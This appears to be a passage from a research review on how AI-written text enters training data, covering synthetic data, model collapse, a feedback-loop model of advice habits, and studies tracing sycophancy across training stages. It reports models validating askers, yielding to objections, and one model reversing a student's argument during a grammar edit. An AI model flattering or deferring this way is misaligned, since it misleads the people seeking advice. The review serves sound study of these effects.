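We can't tell how a classifier scores AI-written pages just from how it was trained. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) ran the closest test of this in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*. They instructed the model Qwen 2.5 72B to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and with two from Nemotron-CC, a training set made by NVIDIA.

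| Classifier | Mean score, original pages | Mean score, AI-rewritten pages |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| Nemotron-CC, trained on Mixtral's ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| Nemotron-CC, trained on Nemotron-4's ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 |

Classifiers score pages from 0 to 5, and developers commonly keep pages that score at least 3. Depending on the classifier, rewriting raised between 5 and just over 7 percent of the pages from 2 or below to at least 3. That is a large gain for a filter as strict as FineWeb-Edu's, which keeps about 9 percent of the text it processes. Scores rose in all 26 subject categories.

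The ratings used to train the classifiers are part of the problem. Human raters and a Llama model used the same instructions to score 100 pages whose scores had changed the most after rewriting. The human scores were 0.77 points lower on average.

The new versions in the experiment were both machine-written and encyclopedic, so a person who rewrote the pages in the same format might have raised the scores just as much. The experiment also tested rewritten pages, while much AI-written advice on the web began as a short prompt. In the study by Tripto and colleagues, a quality classifier placed most AI comments in its middle tier and spread human comments more widely. A developer who keeps only the top tier might then lose more AI text than human text, and one who discards only the bottom tier might lose more human text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), which examines text that people publish to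 sabotage AI training, found that quality classifiers failed to separate generated text from genuine text.

The cleaning steps do not reliably keep AI-written advice out, and some may favour it. No open training set appears to come with an estimate of how much of its text is AI-written. The closest estimate is for the unfiltered August 2026 crawl, in which Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24 percent of readable pages contained AI-written text. If a classifier passed 9 percent of human-written pages and 15 percent of AI-written ones, which is roughly the boost that rewriting gave, the AI-written share would rise from 24 to about 34 percent. If it passed AI-written pages at half the rate of human-written ones, the share would fall to about 14 percent.

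When developers combine old web crawls with new ones, the old crawls dilute the AI-written text in the new ones. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, reviewed the published descriptions of the Llama, GPT and Phi model families. They concluded that developers reuse earlier training data and add newly collected text for each generation, although most reports since 2023 give few details. The FineWeb dataset has grown in the same way. Its first version, described in Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, was built from 96 crawls, most of which predate ChatGPT, and Hugging Face has since added six from 2025. If a developer trained a model evenly on all these crawls, the share of AI-written text in its training data would be far smaller than in the newest crawl. Favouring recent pages would increase that share.

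Vu and colleagues point out that companies' training sets overlap heavily because so many draw on Common Crawl. One AI-written article can therefore enter the training data of several companies' models, including models unrelated to the one that wrote it.

### People who write after using a chatbot

AI can also affect advice that people type themselves. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice on three dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to accept a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes the city they live in now. Participants could not paste text into the editor.

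Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Everyone wrote about the first and third dilemmas without AI.

Two texts about the same job offer will share words whether or not one influenced the other. The researchers therefore compared each person's advice with the chatbot messages that person had received and with those another participant had received from the same model about the same dilemma. The share of the advice's content words that also appeared in the chatbot's messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the person's own conversation than for the other participant's. The advice was also closer in meaning to the person's own conversation. The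 longest shared run averaged fewer than two content words, so people did not copy passages.

This comparison probably understates the influence. Each chatbot gave different participants very similar replies, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.90. If a chatbot raised the same point with everyone and everyone repeated it, the point would appear in both sets of messages, and the comparison would miss that influence.

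Rahman and colleagues found no sign that advice written by people who had used a chatbot was more alike than advice written by the comparison group. But the comparison group had also read AI-written text, so the experiment can't show how alike the advice would have been with no AI involved. The researchers also caution that a statistically non-significant result is not evidence of no effect.

After the conversations, people briefly said they valued personal success more, but this change had largely faded by the third dilemma. If the influence on published advice is just as short-lived, it will mostly affect what people write straight after a chat, such as when someone asks a chatbot about a stranger's problem and then answers the stranger on a forum.

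Heavier use of AI can change the position a text takes as well as its wording. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had 100 Americans write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Among those who had the model write much of the text, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9 percent higher, in relative terms, than in the group without AI (a rise from 30 to about 51 percent, for example, would be an increase of this size). People who used the model only for information or feedback wrote essays much like those written without AI.

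Participants chose how much to rely on the model, so those without strong opinions may have been more likely to let it write. If so, some of the essays' neutrality came from the participants rather than the model. Another model, GPT-4o, judged which essays were neutral.

Abdulhai and colleagues avoided self-selection in a second experiment with 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Three models revised the same drafts as the students, using the same expert feedback. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent, while the students' revisions typically changed the use of any part of speech by less than 5 percent. On an advice forum, such an edit could remove sentences like "this worked for me."

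Even when asked to fix grammar, an AI model could change an essay's argument. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed the "perhaps". The edited essays generally became more supportive of the technology, so AI help doesn't always make writing more neutral, and the direction of the change seems to depend on the task.

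Nobody has measured how much of the text on the web was written in this way. Detectors should flag many of the essays that a model largely wrote or edited. They are much less likely to flag advice that someone typed after a conversation with a model, so estimates of AI-written text probably miss most of that advice.

### Text that developers generate on purpose

Many developers also have models write pretraining text. One common method is to give a model a crawled page and have it rewrite the text, perhaps as an encyclopedia entry or as questions and answers. The rewrite is meant to keep the page's information but uses the model's phrasing.

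The amounts of synthetic data are large and, for open datasets, often published. Nemotron-CC contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion (30 percent) are synthetic. Microsoft's Phi models used synthetic "textbook" data from early on, according to documents that Vu and colleagues reviewed.

Developers train models on synthetic text because it seems to work. Datology AI, a data-curation company, reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on its synthetic dataset, BeyondWeb, scored 2.6 percentage points higher across 14 benchmarks than one trained on Nemotron-CC's high-quality synthetic text. It scored 5.1 points higher than one trained on Cosmopedia, an older synthetic dataset from Hugging Face. The company has an interest in the result. Average benchmark scores are also weak evidence of how a model advises someone with burnout, so a rewriting method could lead to higher scores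 and still give every page the same cautious ending.

It is unclear how much of this text contains advice. The mathematics and code problems among K2-Horizon's 10 trillion synthetic tokens contain little advice on personal decisions such as quitting a job. Rewritten web pages are more of a concern because they cover the same topics as the originals, including sleep, debt and divorce. Belem and colleagues found that rewriting often changes how certain a claim sounds. A nurse's careful page might therefore enter the training set in a model's more confident wording, even though the version on the web was written entirely by a human.

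### Answers from other models in fine-tuning sets

Other models' influence is most direct in post-training, where a developer shows the new model how an assistant should answer. Tülu 3, a post-training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, lists every component of its supervised fine-tuning set. Grouped by who wrote the answers, the 939,344 examples divide roughly as follows:

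| Source of the answers | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Models: synthetic mathematics, code and instruction-following tasks | 506,507 | 54% |
| Models: safety examples and refusals | 110,983 | 12% |
| Models: GPT-4's replies to real users, from the WildChat collection | 100,000 | 11% |
| Mostly people: multilingual answers, academic tasks and other material | 205,222 | 22% |
| People: general conversations and instructions | 16,632 | 2% |

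Models therefore wrote about three-quarters of the answers. Two of the smaller groups are more relevant to advice. WildChat's GPT-4 replies outnumber the general-purpose answers written by people six to one. WildChat contains whatever people happened to ask a chatbot, which presumably includes personal problems. A model fine-tuned on the full set will have been trained on many more examples of how GPT-4 replies to a worried user than of how a person does.

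Later open models were also trained on other models' answers. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face had Qwen3-32B write examples of step-by-step reasoning, some for everyday conversations. Both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 used preference pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and a far smaller Qwen model wrote the rejected one. If the larger Qwen model habitually suggests couples counselling and the smaller one doesn't, the new model could learn from the pairs to suggest it too.

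Fine-tuning sets have also affected which human-written web pages later models are pretrained on. DCLM selected web pages using a classifier that had learned to recognise the AI-written answers in OpenHermes 2.5, a fine-tuning set, as good text.

### AI-written pages in search answers

A model that can search the web may repeat AI-written advice without having trained on it. For example, it could find the supplement shop's article, summarise it and perhaps cite it. He and Govindan cite earlier research in which neural search systems ranked machine-written text above human text, while keyword-matching systems did not. They also cite *Synthetic Sources?*, an audit in which Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) used a commercial detector to look for AI-generated pages among the sources that AI search engines cite.

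A person may get the same advice whether the model learned it in training or found it through search, but the remedies for bad advice differ. A developer can block a bad site from search results today but can't easily remove what a model has already learned from it. Any study of whether training changed a model's advice would also need to switch search off, or it might mistake the effect of search results for an effect of training.

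### Deliberate and accidental routes compared

Where figures exist, AI text added deliberately makes up at least as large a share of training data as AI text collected by accident. Synthetic text makes up 30 percent of Nemotron-CC, and models wrote about three-quarters of Tülu 3's fine-tuning answers. AI text collected by accident might make up a quarter of a very recent web crawl, but much less of a training set that reaches back to 2013.

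Developers also have far more control over the text they commission than over the text they crawl. They know which model wrote the commissioned text and what its instructions were, and they can have it rewritten. Crawled pages that are AI-written aren't known to them as such, and reflect the choices of site owners who wanted to sell something or fill space. But commissioned text often comes from only one or two models, while crawled AI text comes from many models over several years. A tendency in GPT-4o's or Qwen's advice can therefore spread widely through commissioned text, without other models' tendencies to offset it.

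Much of the commissioned text is mathematics and code, while the crawled pages include the health, self-help and how-to articles that people consult. The accidental route may therefore supply more of the AI-written advice in pretraining, even if it supplies less AI-written text overall. Nobody has measured these amounts.

Fine-tuning a model on an earlier model's answers can be enough to pass on a habit, even if people had written every page on the web. For open models such as Olmo 3, the fine-tuning and preference data are therefore an obvious first place to look for the source of a shared habit.

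## What happens when models train on text written by other models?

When models train on earlier models' text, rare advice can disappear and, separately, common habits can become more common. Researchers have mostly studied the loss of rare content, which is the first stage of model collapse. The most alarming results come from experiments in which each model trained only on the previous model's output. Keeping human text in the training data largely prevents collapse, but it doesn't by itself stop a shared habit from spreading.

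### How rare advice disappears

Suppose 1 percent of web pages about burnout suggest checking for sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder that can cause exhaustion. A model learns this proportion exactly and writes 100 new pages. Each page has a 99 percent chance of omitting the suggestion, so the chance that all 100 omit it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If that happens, a second model trained only on those pages would have no example of the suggestion to learn from, and neither would any model trained only on the second model's pages.

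Across many batches of 100 pages, the first model would still include the suggestion on 1 percent of pages overall, because some batches would contain it two or three times. The model therefore isn't biased against the suggestion. But any round could lose it by chance, and later models couldn't recover it from model-written text alone.

In practice, rare content also appears less often in models' writing than in their training text. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) traces this partly to two common settings. Top-p sampling limits a model to the most likely next words, such as those that together have 90 percent of the probability. A temperature below 1 makes likely words more likely. If mentioning sleep apnoea depended on a single word, a temperature of 0.74 would cut its rate from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent. The chance that 100 pages all omit it would then be 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82 percent.

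Chance is much less likely to eliminate a rare suggestion from a large sample. A suggestion with a 0.2 percent chance of appearing on each page would almost certainly appear somewhere in 10,000 pages. Chance alone is therefore mainly a risk for advice on subjects that few pages cover, such as a rare illness or one country's tenancy law. Top-p sampling can eliminate suggestions from a sample of any size, because the model never writes a word outside the cut-off, however many pages it produces. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) adds two sources of error. A model may be unable to represent the pattern in its training text, or the training procedure may fail to find it.

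Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested which features of language disappear first, using LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those passages alone. Rare constructions disappeared before common ones, and constructions that depend on context and the speaker's purpose disappeared before purely grammatical ones. Softened warnings and conditional recommendations might be among those that disappear earlier, though the study did not look at advice.

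The team also started some chains from ordinary text and others from artificially regular text. Both kinds ended with almost the same score, 0.31 and 0.33, for how systematically a sentence's form matches its meaning. This fits a theory developed for human languages, in which a long chain of learners drifts towards whatever they are predisposed to expect. If advice behaved the same way, models' recommendations after many rounds without human text would depend more on the models' own tendencies than on what people had originally published.

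### Replacing human text or adding to it

Model collapse became widely known through a paper that Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They repeatedly trained new models on the previous model's output, in experiments that included a language model with only 125 million parameters. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) summarises their findings as two stages, in which errors first accumulated and the models drifted from the original data, and then rare events disappeared permanently.

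Developers don't normally throw away all their human text, however. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing the old data with adding to it. They pretrained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories, then had each model write a new collection of the same size. The next model trained either on only the new stories or on the original stories plus everything earlier models had written. Prediction error kept rising when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated.

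Having more data did not fully explain the result, because models in the replacement condition still got worse, though more slowly, when trained on equally large collections of purely model-written stories.

The researchers also proved a version of this result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If E₁ is the error of the first model, the expected error after n rounds is

replacing: E₁ × n

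accumulating: E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten rounds, replacement has multiplied the error by 10 and accumulation by only 1.55. The factor for accumulation never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, no matter how many rounds follow, because data from round i makes up only 1/i of the pool when it arrives. This scales its random error by 1/i and its squared error by 1/i².

This is good news about collapse, but it has limits. The "original" stories in the language experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the test included no human-written stories. In a parallel experiment with images of faces, accumulation preserved major features such as gender but lost details such as glasses. The proof also assumes that each round's errors are random, with no consistent direction, so they partly cancel. If every model shifts advice the same way, for example towards couples counselling, the errors add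 up instead.

### Experiments with mixtures

Later models will train on a web that contains both human and AI text. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that naively adding AI text can lead to collapse, while careful selection can reduce the risk or even improve a model. The effect on later models therefore depends largely on the share of AI text and what kind it is.

In the largest controlled test, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of text. They varied the AI-written share of the text from 0 to 100 percent. Some of the AI text was rewritten web pages, and the rest was "textbook" material that a model wrote from keywords or outlines. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it was not trained on.

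Rewritten pages did no harm and often helped. At least in the larger training runs, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. The best share of rewritten text was usually around 30 percent. Models trained only on textbook-style material had notably higher loss, and the best share of that material was often below 5 percent for small models and small amounts of data.

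When a site owner has a model reword an existing advice article, the result is something like Kang's rewritten pages. If the owner just types "write an article about insomnia", the result is closer to the textbooks, because the model has no source to preserve.

Loss is a poor measure of advice, though. It averages over every word, and an article can switch from "leave him" to "talk to him" with very few words changed. The AI text in the study had a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web, but training on it still improved the average loss. A model could therefore get better at predicting text overall while its range of recommendations shrinks. The experiment covered only one round of training, so it can't show what happens when the resulting models write the text for the next round.

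Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, ran 20 rounds of training. In each round they fine-tuned a fresh base model of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, drawn at random from four model families, on 4,000 short texts from a growing pool. They then added the model's texts and new human-written ones to the pool. They measured variety by how far apart the embeddings of 250 generated texts were, and had a larger model rate the texts' quality.

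For a collection of tweets, the results depended strongly on the AI-written share of the new text:

| AI-written share of new text | Change in variety and quality over 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| 1/16 | Almost none |
| 1/8 and 1/4 | Growing losses |
| 1/2 or more | Largest losses, with little difference between shares |

Results differed for other collections. One set of Reddit posts lost both variety and quality, while another lost little of either. Wikipedia paragraphs were most affected at intermediate shares of AI-written text. An estimated 24 percent of the web is AI-written, which is in the range where the tweets had begun to lose variety, but no single threshold applies to every kind of text.

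When Kovač and colleagues trained models on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs together, the generated text for each platform changed mostly independently of the others. Properties of the human text on one platform, such as its quality and variety, rarely predicted how the generated text for another would change. Advice in the style of a forum might therefore stay fairly varied while advice in the style of a wellness article narrows. If so, the AI-written share should be measured for each kind of page, because the average for the whole web could overstate or understate the effect on any one kind.

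One of their tests comes close to measuring an advice norm. They used tweets by US senators to track political lean over the rounds. Strongly left-wing and right-wing tweets became less common and neutral ones more common, although most tweets were still about politics. Firm recommendations might similarly give way to balanced ones. But the models in this experiment had received no preference training, and political tweets are very different from personal advice.

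### Models that train on each other's text

On the web, a model trains on text from many other models as well as its own predecessors. Vu and colleagues tested this with three copies of a 350-million-parameter model, each fine-tuned on a different set of questions, two on science and one on school mathematics. All three then trained for 15 generations on a mixture of their original data and text the three had generated.

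When generated text made up half the training mixture, the models got better at one another's specialities. In one case, a model's loss on another's task fell from about 3 to about 2, matching the specialist's. The three models' performance also became more alike. Training on other models' text can therefore spread useful knowledge while reducing differences between models. A health chatbot might learn about drug interactions from another model's articles and also pick up their tone, although the study compared the models' scores, not their phrasing.

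Having several models can also slow collapse. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, split a fixed amount of training text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. They pooled what the copies wrote, redistributed it and repeated the process for ten rounds. A single model trained on all the data did best at first but quickly got worse. Averaged over the ten rounds, the group of four predicted human-written text best. The group of 16 started badly, because each copy had so little data, but it improved over time.

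Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original text in each round also helped, though less than using several models did. Increasing model size from 125 million to 350 million parameters did not solve the problem, and it made collapse worse in the groups of one or two models.

Hodel and West's copies differed because they were trained on different text, so one could correct another's errors. Commercial assistants share much of their training data and many of their tendencies, so a mixture of them would probably correct fewer errors. The mixture would still preserve a rare suggestion if at least one assistant made it.

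### A small model of the advice loop

Simple arithmetic can show how a shared habit would spread. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Take some habit, such as ending with "every situation is different", and let:

- x be the share of advice in the training text that has the habit;
- h be its share in human-written advice;
- α be the AI-written share of the advice in the training text;
- d be the amount that post-training adds to the habit.

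A base model trained on this text reproduces the habit at rate x. Post-training raises the rate to x + d, and people publish the result. In the next training set, the share is

x(next) = (1 − α)h + α(x + d)

The loop comes to rest when x(next) equals x, which happens at

x = h + αd / (1 − α)

Suppose 30 percent of human advice has the habit and post-training adds 30 percentage points, so h and d are both 0.3. The share of advice in the training text that has the habit then settles at 39 percent if 24 percent of the advice is AI-written, and at 60 percent if half is.

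Post-training might instead override what the base model learned. Suppose it always sets the rate in published AI advice to c = 0.6. Then x(next) = (1 − α)h + αc, which doesn't depend on x, so the share rises once and stays there.

| Training set | α = 0.24, adds | α = 0.24, overrides | α = 0.5, adds | α = 0.5, overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After one round | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
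| After two rounds | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| After three rounds | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Final level | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Both versions give the same result after one round. A researcher who compared web text from before and after ChatGPT could find that the habit had spread, but could not tell whether the loop was reinforcing itself. The versions differ only in later generations, by two percentage points when the AI-written share is 24 percent and by 15 points when it is 50 percent.

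The two cases differ more clearly in the assistants' own advice. If post-training adds to the base model's habit, the rate in published AI advice rises from 0.60 to 0.69 when α is 0.24, and to 0.90 when α is 0.5. If post-training overrides the habit, the rate stays at 0.60 in every generation.

Real post-training probably falls in between. Let s be the fraction of a change in the base model that survives post-training. The final level is h + α(c − h) / (1 − αs), which gives the additive result when s is 1 and the override result when s is 0. With s at one-half, the habit settles at 0.38 for an AI-written share of 24 percent and at 0.50 for a share of 50 percent. The value of s may differ between habits. It may well be above zero for sameness, since Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that fine-tuning could reveal and amplify similar answers but not introduce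 them.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a general limit of the same form. In their setting, each round adds m human-made examples and k model-made ones, and a model departs from its training data by at most δ. The total departure from the human data never exceeds δ(m + k)/m. If α is the AI-written share of the new data, k/(m + k), this limit equals δ/(1 − α), the distance between human advice and published AI advice at the resting point of the loop. The limit is 2δ when models produce half the new data and 5δ when they produce four-fifths.

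Their experiments show how much it matters how far each model's labels depart from the proportions in its training data. In one, an image classifier that started out close to those proportions supplied four-fifths of the new labels. After 90 rounds, the share of images it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. In another, the label "female" was correct for about 70 percent of the people in a set of images, but the first model applied it to 90 percent. With models again supplying four-fifths of the new labels, that share rose to 97 percent within 16 rounds.

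This kind of push can arise without post-training. If two-thirds of pages about burnout recommend negotiating the workload and a model always gives the most common answer, every page it writes will recommend that. Taori and Hashimoto saw something similar when they repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2 on data that included its own sentence completions. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When the model sampled words at random from the likely options, the average number of quotation marks per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable continuation, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the predicted limit.

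The loop equation also assumes that people keep writing as they always have. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) drops this assumption in a mathematical model where writers adapt to a shared AI model and developers retrain it on the writers' text. Retraining affects the outcome only if writers follow the current version of the AI model. If they all follow it to the same degree, its original style fades and it ends up at the average of the styles they would have preferred without it. In this case, nothing pushes the AI model in a particular direction after each retraining, so the result resembles the loop equation with d = 0, which settles at the human rate.

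If post-training does push each time, the loop gets stronger when people imitate AI advice. Suppose people took 10 percent of their habit from AI advice and 90 percent from their own inclinations. With an AI-written share of 24 percent, the additive version would then settle at 0.44 instead of 0.39.

A steady supply of new human advice matters more than an archive of old advice. If people stopped writing advice and each generation of models added as much text as the original human archive contained, the habit's share of the whole collection in the additive version would rise by 15 percentage points in the first round, then by 10, 7.5 and 6, reaching 68.5 percent after four rounds. The increases get smaller, but unlike the random errors in the proof by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, they don't add up to a finite total, so the share would keep rising until it reached 100 percent.

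### Why a share of pages is not α

α should be the AI-written share of the words of advice a model trains on, but Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 24 percent is a share of web pages on all subjects. If 24 percent of advice pages were also AI-written, they would supply about 14 percent of the words if they were half as long as other pages, and about 39 percent if they were twice as long. In the additive version of the loop, the habit would settle at 0.35 with the shorter pages and 0.49 with the longer ones.

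Developers' choices also change the share. About four-fifths of the growth in AI-written pages has come from domains on the edge of the web's link network, so a developer who favours well-connected sites will collect less AI text than one who keeps every readable page. Text that developers generate with models also raises the share if it includes advice.

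## At which stage of training does a model pick up its habits of advice?

Web pages influence a model mainly through pretraining. If a base model already hedges habitually, more hedging on the web could strengthen that habit in later models. The web would have little effect on the habit if developers create it afterwards, with the example answers they use for fine-tuning. In the arithmetic of the advice loop, the web's influence depends on the size of s, the fraction of a change in the base model that survives post-training.

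Researchers can study this with open models whose developers publish a checkpoint, or saved copy, from each stage of training. Different habits seem to appear at different stages. Sympathy and vagueness increase mostly during supervised fine-tuning, while base models already tend to accept an asker's assumptions and favour a few stock ideas.

### Sycophancy scores at each stage

Many researchers have blamed preference training for sycophancy, because people tend to reward answers that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They ran three benchmarks at every stage:

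- SycEval measures how often a model drops a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question for a wrong one when a user disputes it.
- A set of opinion questions by Perez and colleagues measures how often the model sides with a view the user has stated. A score of 50 percent is neutral.
- ELEPHANT scores advice for validation, indirectness and acceptance of the asker's framing.

| Benchmark and model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
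|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval: SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval: Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval: Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions: SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions: Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions: Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT: SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT: Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
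| ELEPHANT: Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On ELEPHANT, its effect ranged from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 4.0. The largest late increase was on the opinion questions, where Olmo 3 gained 11.7 points during a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

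Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is "largely established during pretraining and SFT". That is true of the scores taken together, but the two stages had very different effects on advice. Someone who read only the conclusion might think that pretraining had already made the models' advice sycophantic. ELEPHANT scores rose by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), nearly all of the rise from base model to finished assistant. On SycEval, by contrast, the base models had the highest scores and fine-tuning lowered them.

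The combined ELEPHANT score also hides differences between habits. The next table gives the range across the three families on the benchmark's 3,027 open-ended advice questions.

| Source of the answers | Validation | Indirectness | Accepts the asker's framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 19% | 63% |
| Base models | 37–47% | 37–59% | 91–94% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 65–84% | 88–91% | 90–96% |
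| Final models | 60–88% | 88–94% | 82–96% |

Models became much more validating and indirect after pretraining. The base models already accepted the asker's framing far more often than humans did, and later training hardly changed this. If someone asks how to make a partner less jealous of their friends, a base model will probably take the jealousy as given, but it is much less likely than a finished assistant to open with sympathy.

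The base models' scores are the least reliable in the table, because only 31 to 48 percent of their answers were coherent and addressed the question, and the table leaves out the rest. With all answers included, the base models validated the asker in 22 to 30 percent of cases and were indirect in 20 to 35 percent, which is closer to the human rates. The coherent answers may be the ones in which a base model happened to imitate a chatbot or an advice column, so they could overstate how often base models are validating or indirect.

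In SmolLM3, some of the rise in indirect answers may have come before supervised fine-tuning. Its developers added a mid-training stage on reasoning examples between the base model and fine-tuning, and after that stage 80 percent of its coherent answers were already indirect. The comparison is rough because the model was writing out its reasoning at that point.

Preference training had a clearer effect on responses to the 2,000 Reddit posts in ELEPHANT whose readers judged the poster to be in the wrong. It raised indirectness from 66 to 84 percent in Olmo 3 and from 67 to 83 percent in Tülu 3, though indirectness fell slightly in SmolLM3. Preference training can therefore make a model less direct with someone who is at fault while barely changing its combined score, which leaves this measure out.

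Yang and colleagues also looked for the training data responsible. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguishes agreeing with a user from disagreeing, and measured how strongly samples of the training data activated it. Pretraining text activated it least. Fine-tuning and preference data activated it to a similar degree on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. In each model family, the four datasets that activated it most all came from fine-tuning. These datasets tended to contain subjective material and cheerful words such as "glad" and "pleased". Strong activation doesn't prove that a dataset caused the behaviour, and the difference in format between chats and web pages could affect the comparison with pretraining text.

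### Why studies disagree about base models

Different studies have traced sycophancy to pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain much of the disagreement by separating how strongly a model favoured its original answer from how far the user's claim shifted it away from that answer. Together, these determine whether the model changes its answer.

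They used multiple-choice questions, for which a model assigns a probability to each option. The model's firmness is its lead over the wrong option that the user suggests:

lead = ln(probability of its own answer / probability of the suggested answer)

A user's suggestion can flip a model's answer to the suggested one only if it erases the original answer's lead, measured here as the natural log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Suppose one model gives its own answer 90 percent and the suggested answer 5 percent, a lead of 2.9. Another gives them 60 and 30 percent, a lead of 0.7. A suggestion that reduces both leads by 1 flips only the second model's answer. Post-training tends to make models more confident in their answers, so a finished assistant may change its answer less often than its base model even when the suggestion reduces both models' leads by the same amount.

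Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages and found two habits with different origins. Every base model already deferred to claims in the question, and shifted its answer further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. But when a user responded to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept it. Every post-trained checkpoint gave up its answer more often than its base model did, even when the researchers compared answers that the models held equally firmly.

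This seems to conflict with the SycEval scores, where the base models gave way most, but the tests differ. Every SycEval challenge names a wrong answer, often with invented evidence, and half of the challenges come before the question. SycEval therefore measures whether a model defers to a claim as well as whether it gives in to an objection.

A model could easily learn from ordinary text to defer to claims, since a professor's statement is often a good clue to the right answer. AI-written articles are unlikely to teach it to give in to objections, because an article about insomnia, for example, contains no conversation in which a reader objects. It could learn this from forum threads or published chat transcripts.

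*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed this behaviour in much finer detail, using 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages. Huang and Cai gave each model a short account of a moral situation, such as one by a person who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, then had the user state the opposite opinion, challenge the verdict or add a neutral remark. They measured how much more often the model reversed the verdict under pressure than after the neutral remark.

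Most models yielded to an opposing opinion before post-training, but the timing varied. K2-Horizon yielded from the first checkpoint tested. Apertus, an open Swiss model, yielded little until supervised fine-tuning, when the opinion's effect rose from 10 to 27 percentage points. In Olmo 3, the effect jumped from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps of the start of mid-training, when its developers introduced instruction data.

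So a habit can appear before post-training without coming from ordinary web pages. Instruction data consist of requests and answers, like the examples used in fine-tuning. Such data may not be enough to produce the habit on their own, since Apertus's pretraining data also included instruction-style sources and the model still yielded little. Huang and Cai caution that several things change at once between stages, so their results show when yielding rose but don't establish what caused it.

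The base model mattered little to which questions each model yielded on. For Tülu 3, a first prediction of the finished model's pattern used how often an earlier checkpoint changed its verdicts without pressure. Adding that checkpoint's response to pressure removed 85 percent of the remaining error when the checkpoint was Tülu 3's own preference-trained one, but only 19 percent when it came from another assistant built on the same Llama base model. On the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a reversal from 12 to 94 percent in Hermes 3, a Llama-based assistant, and from 49 to 60 percent in Meta's own Llama assistant.

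Five versions of Olmo 3 skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For these versions, the base model predicted much more of the final pattern, between 33 and 94 percent of the remaining error. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning removes much of a base model's own pattern. Huang and Cai tested only one-word verdicts, so the result may not apply to open-ended advice.

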